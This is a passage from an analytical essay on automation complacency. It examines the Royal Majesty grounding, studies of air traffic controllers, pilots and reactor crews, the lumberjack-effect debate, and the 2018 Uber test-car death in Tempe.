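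The chief officer couldn't see the buoy clearly because of the glare of the setting sun. At 7:30 pm he told the captain that they had passed the BA buoy, but didn't mention that he had identified it only by radar. The buoy was evidence independent of the chart and the map, but he used the map to decide which buoy it was.

The second officer took over at 8 pm and reduced the range of the radar from 12 miles to six. This is normal near land because it shows nearby dangers in more detail, but it also left Nantucket off the screen. Over the next two and a half hours he received several signs that something was wrong:

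- At about 8:30 pm a lookout reported a yellow light, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the traffic lanes can't usually see.
- At 8:42 pm a fishing boat called a "cruise boat" by radio and gave a position about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was. The fishermen agreed among themselves, in Portuguese, that the ship was in the wrong place.
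- The second buoy, BB, did not appear. The ship should have passed it at around 9:20 pm.
- Shortly after 10:10 pm a lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead, a sign of shallows.

The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports and did nothing more. When the captain asked whether he had seen the BB buoy, he said he had. He later testified that he said this because the GPS showed the ship on track and "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy".

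At about 10:20 pm the ship swerved without warning, and he switched to manual steering. The captain ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar at a range of 12 miles and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship grounded at 10:25 pm before the helmsman could respond. The depth alarm, which the officers normally set to three metres at sea, was still at the zero setting they used in port. At three metres it might have warned them 40 minutes earlier.

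Each sign was fairly easy to dismiss by itself. Suppose the second officer began his watch believing the odds that the ship was far off course were 1 to 10,000. Suppose also that when a ship is on course, lookouts report strange red lights on one voyage in 20, the radar misses a buoy on one in 50, and pale water appears on one in 100. When a ship is far off course, all three are certain. If the signs are independent, the lights raise the odds to 1 to 500, the missing buoy raises them to 1 to 10, and the water raises them to 10 to 1. But if he dismisses each sign and returns to his original odds before the next, the odds never rise above 1 to 100.

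These figures are invented, and they leave out the other reports the lookouts made. Lookouts, as Lützhöft and Dekker point out, tend to report everything they see, and the second officer heard the four reports that mattered among the rest. An investigator who knows where the ship was can pick out those four, which makes the officer's mistake look worse in hindsight.

### How busy were the officers?

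The NTSB did not measure workload, but little in its account suggests it was heavy. Each officer worked four hours and then had eight hours off. The autopilot steered, the sea was calm and visibility was at least ten miles. Two lookouts helped the second officer. He had slept about seven hours after his previous evening watch and napped for two hours before this watch. The investigators ruled out fatigue.

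Lützhöft and Dekker do find two busy periods. They suggest that the work of leaving port kept the officers from noticing the one-second alarm. This is possible, but the harbour pilot had left 20 minutes before the first interruption, and the officers would probably have missed such a faint sound on a quiet day too. The other busy period was around 8:30 pm, when the lookouts' reports, a visit from the captain and the radio call came close together. That might explain a delay of a few minutes in following up on the lights, but not a delay of nearly two hours.

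The multiple-task account fits the 1993 experiment well but doesn't fit this accident. In the experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures. The ship's officers had little else to do but noticed nothing wrong. The main reason may be that the gauge pointers visibly moved, while the ship's displays showed no visible change apart from a few small letters.

Underload is a plausible alternative explanation. The autopilot's own manual warned that a navigator who oversees a faultless system might lose interest in it, and the manufacturer suggested automating the supervision as well. But no officer testified to being bored or drowsy, and the second officer answered his lookouts and the captain promptly. The accident shows that a light task load did not protect the ship, but it does not show that the light load caused the errors.

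The officers' light workload makes their reduced checking harder to justify as a use of time. A busy operator may have good reason to skip a check, but these officers would have given up very little to compare the GPS with Loran-C once a watch. It would have taken a minute or two at a chart table they already visited every hour. The ship had been in service for three years, or about 6,600 four-hour watches. If one GPS failure costing $7 million was likely in that time, each comparison was worth about $1,000. Even if such failures were 100 times rarer, it was worth about $10. These estimates leave out the risk to passengers.

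### The dispute over the word "complacency"

The NTSB's investigators wrote of the officers' "overreliance" on automation, and the word "complacency" appears in their analysis only in the title of the 1993 flight-task paper they cite. They named this overreliance as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, deficiencies in the design and procedures of the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs that the ship was off course.

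Lützhöft and Dekker still object to the way the investigators judged the crew. The NTSB cited research showing that people are poor monitors of reliable machines, and then faulted the officers for monitoring poorly. They argue that saying what people should have done doesn't explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. They also distinguish data that was available from data a person could realistically observe. "DR" was available for 33 hours, but an officer would have had to walk to the back of the bridge and look for something he didn't expect.

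The NTSB was inconsistent about hindsight. It thought it reasonable for the second officer to ignore the radio call, partly because the position was so far from where he believed he was. Yet it faulted him for ignoring the red lights, which also conflicted with his belief. Some of the difference is justified, because the radio call was confusing and did not sound urgent. But if his firm belief excuses him for ignoring the call, it should arguably also partly excuse him for ignoring the lights.

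In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel turned this kind of objection against the concept of complacency itself. It is their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion about the mind that researchers treat as a scientific explanation. They argue that "complacency" replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things that can be measured, that it cannot be falsified, and that people easily stretch it to situations it was never meant to cover. They would rather study what people do than infer uncertain states of mind. Dekker and David Woods had made a related criticism in 2002.

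Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending the concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around them). They cited a large body of experiments to argue that researchers can measure each concept separately from a person's performance. They added that the concepts call for different remedies. For example, an overloaded officer needs fewer tasks, while one who trusts a faulty receiver needs better information about it.

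This is a good answer to the claim that all such concepts are empty, but complacency was not one of the three. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 definition came closer to meeting the objection because it compares a person's checks with a standard. Dekker remained unconvinced, and in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015) he cited John Flach's old warning that models of this kind are circular. For example, an investigator might say that the second officer missed the signs because he had lost situation awareness, and then offer the missed signs as proof that he had lost it.

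*Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) responds that situation awareness belongs to a whole system rather than to one person in it. This fits the Royal Majesty quite well. The Loran-C receiver on the bridge had the correct position throughout, and the autopilot received a warning with every GPS position that the data was invalid, but no person or device put the two together. Hollnagel and Dekker have since gone further and traced the troubles of human factors as a discipline to its habit of treating people as components.

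### What the word adds here

"Complacency" explains very little about the first day. The faint alarm, the tiny letters and the unread label are enough to explain why the officers did not notice the switch to dead reckoning, and even a suspicious crew would probably have missed it.

It is harder to say whether the missing comparisons with Loran-C count as complacency under Parasuraman and Manzey's definition, because the answer depends on the standard used to judge the officers. They fell well short of the traditional rule of using two independent sources. The ship's own rules were looser. A company circular instructed officers to check the position at least every 30 minutes but didn't specify how, and the captain asked only for hourly plots. Under those rules, the officers' main lapse was plotting the position every hour when they were supposed to check it every half-hour, and more plots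 from the same receiver would not have helped.

The second officer, who most openly ignored Loran-C, had joined the ship only 40 days earlier, so he probably picked up the practice from his colleagues rather than from a long run of good results of his own. The usual explanation for such lapses, that people grow careless after uneventful use, therefore fits him poorly. The NTSB suggested that years of reliable GPS had made a second source seem unnecessary, but the chief officer, who had far more experience of the system, at least claimed to compare GPS with Loran-C. A company that wanted to change the practice would have to change the bridge's routine, since warning individuals about complacency would not address how the habit spread.

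Neither the displays nor the procedures fully explain the last two hours. The bridge guide told officers to call the captain if they failed to sight a navigation mark on time. The second officer had seen the buoys on earlier trips, both by eye and on radar. He knew he hadn't seen the BB buoy, but he told the captain that he had. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that, to him, reporting the buoy may have amounted to reporting that the ship had reached the buoy's position. This explanation is believable, but it still means that he trusted the map more than what he could see.

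"Over-trust" describes this more exactly than "complacency" because it identifies what he trusted and doesn't imply that he was lazy or pleased with himself. The over-trust explanation is still open to challenge, since sailors were overconfident about their positions long before GPS, and an officer with a wrong pencil mark on a paper chart might have explained away the same lights. One grounding can't separate over-trust in automation from general overconfidence about position, but researchers could test the difference by giving officers the same false position on a live map or a paper chart and seeing which group questioned it sooner.

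The spacecraft experiment suggests one remedy that better displays would not provide: letting operators see a failure in training. The second officer had learned the system in three weeks of routine operation, and the NTSB thought he had probably had very little practice with malfunctions. At almost no cost, the company could have disconnected the antenna during his training and let him watch the map continue as normal.

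## Air traffic controllers, pilots and reactor crews: complacency among experts

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or other novices who had known their automation for a few hours or days. Experts might monitor it better because they know what normal operation looks like and would have to answer for an accident, or worse because they have watched similar equipment work for years. Simulator studies of air traffic controllers and airline pilots suggest that skill gives limited protection against complacency. Studies of reactor operators have found less cause for worry, but they tested a different kind of failure.

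### Controllers with a conflict detector

Two aircraft are in conflict when their present courses would bring them too close together. Controllers normally find conflicts by comparing positions, speeds and altitudes on a radar screen. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers an aid that predicted conflicts. The simulated traffic followed "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots would share decisions with controllers.

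When the aid worked reliably, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment, the aid failed to predict one conflict, and controllers were better at detecting that conflict without it. Eye-tracking showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less than those who caught it.

This partly answers Moray and Inagaki's objection, because it records the checking as well as the outcome. It doesn't show how often a controller with a good aid should check the radar, but a missed conflict can end in a collision, so even a small chance of a miss justifies a lot of checking.

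The students in Thackray and Touchstone's study caught nearly as many conflicts with an aid as without one, but they had only the radar to watch. The controllers had several tasks, and dividing their attention probably did more harm than their expertise could prevent.

The effect of extra work on monitoring also depends on where the work comes from. In another simulation with professional controllers, data controllers, who assist the radar controllers, looked less at the radar and more at the decision tool when they had more automation. When traffic was heavier, they looked more at the radar and trusted the automation less. Extra aircraft appear on the display that needs watching, unlike the tracking and fuel tasks in the 1993 experiment, so a busier controller has more reason to look at it. More automation also raised workload in this simulation, whereas Metzger and Parasuraman's aid lowered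 it, so a tool that gives controllers something else to read doesn't necessarily save effort.

### The false engine-fire warning

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested airline pilots who flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. During simulated flights, the automation sometimes failed to do or report something, and once gave a false warning of an engine fire.

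The pilots missed 55% of the events that the automation failed to report. Every pilot shut down the engine after the false fire warning, although the other instruments showed no sign of a fire. Afterwards, 67% of them remembered at least one confirming sign that had not been there.

Shutting down the engine may have been a reasonable decision. If leaving a burning engine running is 100 times as bad as shutting down a healthy one, a pilot should shut the engine down whenever the probability of a fire is above about 1%. Suppose that half of all fire warnings are genuine and that 95% of real fires also show up on other instruments. A pilot who gets a warning but finds the other instruments normal should then put the probability of a fire at about 5%, which is high enough to justify a shutdown.

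But a pilot who reasoned this way would remember that the other instruments had been normal. The false memories suggest that many pilots either had not looked at those instruments or had not taken in what they saw, like the students in the spacecraft experiment who reported a normal nitrogen flow. A less worrying explanation is that pilots who describe a decision afterwards may fill gaps in their memory with the signs that usually accompany a fire, so a false memory doesn't prove that a pilot believed in those signs when he shut down the engine.

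The 55% figure needs a comparison, since pilots might have missed some of the same events without automation. Mosier and Skitka's research group had assumed that automation made people less vigilant, and later tested this. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates tracked a target, reported their position at points on a map and responded to gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

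The aid did not alert students to six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed only 0.18. In another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these instructions 3.92 times on average, and all but one student followed at least one.

By their own account, these students did not trust the aid too much. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They also found the experiment as difficult as the other group did, so they had not relaxed because the aid made the work feel easy. Yet they evidently watched the gauges less, even though they expected the aid to miss nearly one event in five.

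The aid was still useful. Students gave about 11 more correct responses with it on the 88 events it handled correctly, and about six fewer on the other 12. Overall, they scored 88.7 out of 100 with the aid and 83.7 without it. An airline would have to judge whether the six extra errors were more serious than the 11 that the aid prevented.

### A second pilot, instructions and accountability

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. The same research group compared two-person crews with people working alone, among both students and professional pilots. Crews still made automation-related errors, even when the researchers improved the displays or trained people to verify what the automation was doing. The false memories of an engine fire also occurred in crews.

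Two pilots who sit in the same cockpit and read the same screens are unlikely to miss events independently. One may also assume that the other is watching, as people sometimes do when they share responsibility. So if each pilot misses 55% of events, the share that both miss is probably higher than the 30% or so expected if their misses were independent.

A second pilot may add little even without any such assumption. Suppose that half of all events are too inconspicuous for anyone to notice, and that each pilot misses 10% of the rest. A lone pilot then misses 55% of all events, and a crew of two still misses just over 50%. A third pilot would hardly help, so the airline would need a better display.

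Students who learned specifically about automation bias and the errors it causes made fewer omission errors. This qualifies the general view that instructions don't work, although the students were novices tested soon after their training. For the professional pilots, the best predictors of performance were how well they had flown an ordinary leg of the flight and how important an event was. Pilots who give more attention to important events may be dividing their time sensibly, in which case a miss rate that counts every event equally would understate how well they monitor.

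Mosier and colleagues also tried to make pilots more careful by holding some of them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. The researchers later found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

An airline can't conclude from this that a stronger sense of accountability would reduce errors. The researchers made the comparison after they had seen the results, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. An employer could impose accountability as the experimenters did, but that did not reduce errors, possibly because professional pilots already felt so accountable that the experimenters' demands added little.

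### The lumberjack effect

In the controllers' experiment, the aid improved routine work but made one failure harder to catch. Some researchers think this is a general rule, and that both effects grow as automation does more of the job. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

Applying the rule requires a way to compare how automated two machines are. Researchers usually divide a job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A conflict detector helps with the first stage if it highlights nearby aircraft, the second if it predicts a conflict, the third if it recommends a turn, and the fourth if it sends the instruction to the aircraft. The degree of automation rises when a machine covers later stages or does more within a stage, for example by recommending one turn instead of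 listing five.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The experiments ranged from process control to aviation and used different measures, so the researchers ranked the versions of the automation within each experiment, first from least to most automated and then by how well people performed. They counted versions that did not differ significantly as tied.

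The two rankings were compared with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is +1 if performance improves with every step up in automation, −1 if it worsens with every step, and 0 if there is no overall trend. For example, if the most automated of three versions in an experiment gives the best performance and the other two tie, tau is about 0.82.

The average tau for routine performance was +0.51 across 16 experiments. For performance after the automation failed, it was −0.34 across nine experiments. In five of those nine, people did worse as the degree of automation rose. Operators' situation awareness (−0.29) and workload (−0.24) also tended to fall, but these results varied more.

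A ranking doesn't reflect the size of an effect. A one-second delay counts as much as a crash if both are statistically significant, and a large but uncertain difference in a small experiment counts as zero. The average shows that the trade-off usually runs in the predicted direction, but designers can't use it to estimate how much worse people will do after a failure.

Onnasch and her colleagues found a much stronger trade-off when they looked only at the six experiments where automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They suggested that people who choose their own actions keep a better grasp of what is happening, and advised designers to leave operators some part in choosing and carrying out actions if they may have to take over. The advice is sensible, but the −0.90 deserves less weight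 than its size suggests, because only two of the six experiments, one of them the spacecraft experiment, measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group.

These figures also concern failures in which the automation stopped completely and people had to do its job by hand. They are relevant to Bainbridge's worry about people taking over, but they don't show whether people notice when a machine that is still running gives a wrong answer. The meta-analysis counted errors like those of Mosier's pilots as signs of poor awareness and left them out of its figure for performance after a breakdown.

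### Reactor crews

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. Only three used experts, and another used Air Force personnel who were new to the task. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that the results would apply to professional operators of complex plants. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they re-examined four older studies in nuclear control-room simulators and found little sign of the trade-off.

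In one of these, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators supported it when something failed. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled the whole plant, so the researchers expected them to lose track of events. The researchers searched performance data, video, computer logs and interviews for such cases, and picked out 17 probable ones from 144. After process experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected problems were absent. But they describe the study as exploratory, and it also varied staffing, displays and scenario difficulty.

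A 1998 study raises a more basic problem, which is that a single ranking of a power plant's automation may not mean much. Experts had sorted six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting by counting and timing the actions of the plant's automatic controllers, safety systems and human operators, but they could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula. In a laboratory it is easy to say that an aid that acts is more automated than one that only advises, but a power plant has many automatic devices working at once.

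The other two studies, both from 2002, were controlled experiments with computerised procedures. Reactor operators follow step-by-step procedures, and a computer can take over varying amounts of that work. In the first, which used a simulator owned by the French utility EDF, automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, awareness or the response to failures. Jamieson and Skraaning note that most participants were engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the computerised procedures, but their summary table lists the participants as licensed operators.

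The main evidence in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) comes from the second experiment, which used licensed reactor crews in Norway. The crews' awareness increased with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Their workload and response to failures did not change measurably.

### Did the automation fail?

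Wickens and three colleagues, including Onnasch and Manzey, replied in the same journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They agreed that the field needed more studies with real operators but thought this one had tested something other than the lumberjack effect. In the crucial scenario, a valve in the plant's pressure-relief system failed to close, but the computerised procedures for dealing with that system did not fail. An aid that gives more help with a fault might well improve the crew's response to it.

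This is their best objection, but it would be weaker if the stuck valve had made the procedure system wrong, for instance by causing it to mark an unfinished step as complete. The crew would then have had to catch a mistake by the automation, even though the fault began in the plant. If the system's advice stayed correct, the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the advice is wrong.

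They also questioned the measure of awareness, which asked operators which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews answered after the scenario, so their answers could not show what they knew during it. The more automated procedures may simply have shown crews which readings were important.

The experiment had only eight crews in each condition. If each crew works under two conditions, an experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than about 1.2 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a moderate decline in performance. But low power can't explain why awareness went up, so that result depends on the quality of the awareness measure. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off.

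When the procedures were more automated, the operators rated their cooperation with the automation as worse and felt less in touch with the task. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed these ratings too readily. Ratings are weak evidence of how people perform, as the students who underestimated their aid show. But experienced operators may sense that they have less spare capacity for an emergency harder than the simulated one, and a safety manager would want to know that before an accident.

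In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their conclusion and again warned designers that evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work was lacking. They suspected that any effect outside the laboratory was trivially small. In an earlier exchange, they had gone further and endorsed the view that simple and complex systems "differ in kind as opposed to degree". If that were strictly true, a result from one reactor simulator would also be a poor guide to other plants.

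Their case also depends on how the meta-analysis scored the aviation studies. Following the meta-analysis, their table of experiments in complex settings gives Metzger and Parasuraman's study a zero on all six measures. Yet Metzger and Parasuraman reported that the aid they tested improved performance when it was reliable, and that controllers detected a conflict less well when it was not. Sarter and Schroeder found a similar trade-off in an experiment with airline pilots, but the table includes only the routine benefit. The two studies therefore add nothing to the case for a trade-off among professionals, though they look like evidence for one. Both concern wrong or missing advice, whereas the table's column for failures covers a return to manual work.

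The main differences between the tests are these:

| | Meta-analysis | Conflict detector | Second reactor experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Mostly students | Experienced controllers | Licensed crews |
| Setting | Mostly simple simulations | Medium-fidelity simulator with several tasks | Full control-room simulator |
| What failed | All of the automation | One prediction by the aid | A valve in the plant |
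| Workload with more automation | Slightly lower | Lower when the aid was reliable | No measurable change |
| Response to the failure | Usually worse | Worse | No measurable change |

Expertise can't explain this pattern by itself, because the controllers were experts too. Realism might, since the reactor simulator was closer to real work. Workload might also explain it if the computerised procedures freed little of the crews' time, because the crews would then have had no spare attention to move elsewhere and no reason to watch the plant less. However, Skitka's students missed more with an aid than without one, even though they reported the same workload, so this explanation should be treated with caution. The type of failure is the simplest explanation, and researchers could test it by having the procedure system itself give a licensed crew a wrong step.

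### Failures that experts can predict

The dispute has since turned to what should count as a failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had defined failure either too narrowly or too broadly, and used three aviation incidents to show what the narrow definition leaves out. Laboratory automation usually just stops working or misses something, for no reason the operator can see. In real systems, a faulty sensor may feed bad data to a computer that then works as designed, or two automatic systems may work against each other. Skraaning and Jamieson call these systemic failures, and the failure of the Royal Majesty's autopilot would qualify. The journal published 15 commentaries on their article, and none argued that the usual laboratory failures are representative.

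Experiments that scatter automation failures at random may underestimate how well experts cope. Participants can learn only how often the failures happen, and a controller with 20 years' experience learns that no faster than a student. Real automation tends to fail in particular conditions. A controller might discover that her conflict detector does badly when aircraft are climbing, and watch the radar more closely at those times. She can't use that knowledge when failures are random, nor can she use it on the rarest failures, which she has never seen.

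Results on systemic failures are still scarce. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes a new simulator laboratory for studying how these failures affect operators and testing ways to help. Its scenarios involve automatic systems that conflict with each other or don't detect when they have reached their limits. Operators take the tests one at a time, so the experiments can isolate how each person responds, but they can't show whether a colleague in the control room would have caught a mistake.

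## The Tempe test-car death: watching with too little to do

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the car's operator and only occupant, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one the previous autumn.

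The controllers and pilots in the simulator studies had several tasks to do at once, but Vasquez had very little to do as long as the car drove well. It had not required her to act in the previous 19 minutes.

### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

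| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travelling at 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg 350 feet ahead; software classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Class alternates between "other" and "vehicle"; predicted path stays clear of the car | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Class changes to "bicycle"; predicted path still clear of the car | Looking down |
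| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle", directly ahead; software holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still held back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Takes the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had programmed the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over, but the car gave no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether.

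Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. This left the operator's attention as nearly the only remaining safeguard. In a simulation by Volvo, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's path and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but it suggests how much protection Uber had given up.

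The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking. The range is wide because the car was leaving a bend when the radar first detected her, and drivers in a bend seldom look beyond their own lane. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found it much easier to see there than on the car's video, where she seems to emerge from darkness about two seconds before impact. In a police test, an officer driving at 5 mph saw a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet, but that distance is a best case because the officer presumably knew what to look for.

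### Where the operator was looking

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent nearly 11 minutes, or 34% of the time, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. At 45 mph, a car covers a third of a mile in that time. In roughly the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

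Glances like these usually have no consequences. If the seven long ones averaged 4.5 seconds, a hazard that gave her three seconds to respond would have had about a 6% chance of falling entirely within one of them. Such hazards are also rare, so an operator could work many shifts this way without finding out that it was dangerous.

What she was looking at is still disputed. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 pm, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. She told its investigators that this phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been attending to the tablet operators used to report problems with the car. The tablet's log shows that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. She could have looked at it without touching it, but it was mounted higher than where the camera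 shows her looking.

Her lawyers later disputed this account. Kratter and Morrison (2022), in *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter to the county prosecutor, wrote that she was only listening to the show, which was playing through the car's speakers from a personal phone on the passenger seat. They said that the phone by her knee was her work phone, and that Uber required her to keep up with messages on it. They based this on the colours of the two phone cases in the video. They also said that Uber encouraged operators to listen to podcasts, audiobooks or shows to avoid becoming complacent.

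This account comes from advocates and contradicts what Vasquez had told the investigators about both phones and the tablet, but it is specific enough to check against the video. No court did so at trial, because Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*. The prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

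If the lawyers are right, she may have had to read her employer's messages while she watched the road, much as the people in the 1993 flight task had to steer and manage fuel while they watched the gauges. If she was watching a talent show instead, she chose the second task herself.

### One operator instead of two

Uber told investigators that the tablet had made reporting simple enough for one person to do both jobs, and that smaller crews let it run more cars. The NTSB thought the change had added to the remaining operator's workload, since she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The change had also removed a second person who might notice a hazard or remind her of her duties.

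The change probably lowered her workload in another way. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), the person in the driver's seat used to call out the obstacles and signs ahead, while a partner checked on a laptop that the car had detected them. This required the operator to keep looking at the road, much as extra aircraft in the air traffic simulation led controllers to look at the radar. The task Uber introduced in its place interrupted monitoring instead of supporting it, and the operator had nobody to talk to between interruptions.

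Other operators told Wired that it was harder to resist their phones when they were alone. On his first day without a partner, Adam Caplinger took a photo at a red light and reported himself. The video showed that he had kept typing after the car started moving, which he did not remember. Flavio Beltran, who had designed the office poster warning operators not to use their phones, was fired for photographing a plane's trail. Both men said they would not have done it with someone else in the car. They had reason to blame the company that fired them, but they may well be right, because a partner keeps an operator company and can also see what he is doing.

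Operators also recalled that concentrating had been easier in the early days, when the cars made frequent and dramatic mistakes. This fits the vigilance research, in which people detect more signals when signals are common. It also fits the idea that the work became too dull as the cars improved.

Every car recorded its operator, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and fired nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. She had no reprimands and had recently won a performance award. Five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division urged executives to put a second operator back in every car.

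### What the Board said about complacency

The NTSB called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", whereas its report on the Royal Majesty had used the term "overreliance". It determined that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture.

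By Parasuraman and Manzey's definition, this is a clearer case of complacency than the ship grounding. Uber required operators to watch the road and banned phones, so it is clear which standard applies. But the term "complacency" covers both a bored operator who picks up a phone and a busy one who reads a work message, and an employer would need different remedies for the two.

In *Death By Uber 1*, the first part of a critical series on the crash, Green stresses that Vasquez had already completed 72 routine laps and that the car's detection system was faulty. The NTSB named her failure to monitor as the probable cause, but also wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. The NTSB's claim about humans is too sweeping, since people in the 1993 experiment caught nearly all the failures when they had only the gauges to watch.

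The two findings can be reconciled, though. Research on monitoring predicts how a group of operators will behave, but an individual operator can still be judged for what they did. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe. If only one shift in 100 included a long spell of looking away, there would be two or three such spells, on average, each time all the operators worked a shift. Uber could have foreseen that without knowing which operators would do it, and looking away for 26 seconds would still be a serious breach of the rules.

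### Does attention shrink when there is little to do?

Young and Stanton argue in *Attention and automation* that an operator whose car drives itself may have less attention left for emergencies than we would expect. According to their malleable attentional resources theory, a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the workload is lighter, so when the automation fails and demand suddenly rises, the operator cannot meet it.

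Suppose a driver has a capacity of 100, in invented units. Driving by hand takes 60, supervising the automation takes 20, and an emergency takes 80. She can cope with the emergency if her capacity is fixed, but not if it has shrunk to 50 during a quiet hour, even if she has been watching the road the whole time.

The evidence comes mainly from a driving simulator. In *Automotive automation*, Young and Stanton (1997) reported early results that automation reduced drivers' workload and that a significant proportion of drivers could not effectively take back control when it failed. These results don't establish why, as people may take over badly when they notice the failure late, have their feet away from the pedals or are surprised.

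In a later experiment, reported in *Malleable attentional resources theory*, Young and Stanton tried to measure attentional capacity itself. Drivers worked on a visual puzzle whenever driving left them time. The researchers divided the number of correct answers by the time drivers spent looking at the puzzle. The more of the driving the car did, the fewer correct answers drivers gave per second of looking, which the theory explains as a loss of capacity.

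A simpler explanation is that a driver with nothing else to do has no reason to hurry. If she spends eight seconds on a puzzle that she could solve in four, her score per second halves although her capacity is unchanged. A better test would measure whether drivers with more automation were still slower when the puzzle was urgent or speed was rewarded. The theory would also be more useful with estimates of how quickly capacity shrinks and how long it takes to recover, since a driver may have only two seconds to react.

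### Boredom and the second task

Research on boredom offers a rival explanation, in which the operator's capacity stays the same but she uses it for something else. *Boring thoughts and bored minds* (2018) treats boredom as a sign that someone has failed to engage her attention in an activity she values, either because its demands don't match her mental resources or because it doesn't match her goals. *Mind wandering as an exploratory response to boredom*, a review of research on both states, describes the function of boredom as signalling that attention should go elsewhere.

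The manager who trained Vasquez told Wired that she took her training so seriously that she appeared stressed. Indifference is therefore a less plausible explanation than the mismatch between having to stay alert and having little to do. The car had repeated the same 11-mile loop, and she rarely had to intervene.

The two accounts differ on how well an operator who keeps her eyes and mind on the road would respond in an emergency. She should still respond badly if capacity shrinks, but well if boredom is the problem, because she has resisted it.

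Boredom could also explain how underload and competing tasks can both lead to missed failures. The 1993 experimenters gave people extra tasks, and a bored operator who picks up a phone divides her attention in the same way. A phone is more distracting than a fuel gauge because its makers designed it to hold people's attention, while a gauge needs only an occasional glance. The people who watched only the gauges in 1993 had no phones, and the automation failed at least twice every ten minutes, so they had little chance to get bored.

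If this account is right, extra work will help an operator only if it keeps her looking at the road, as calling out obstacles to a partner does, unlike reading messages. Audio falls in between, since it relieves boredom and leaves the eyes free but still takes some attention.

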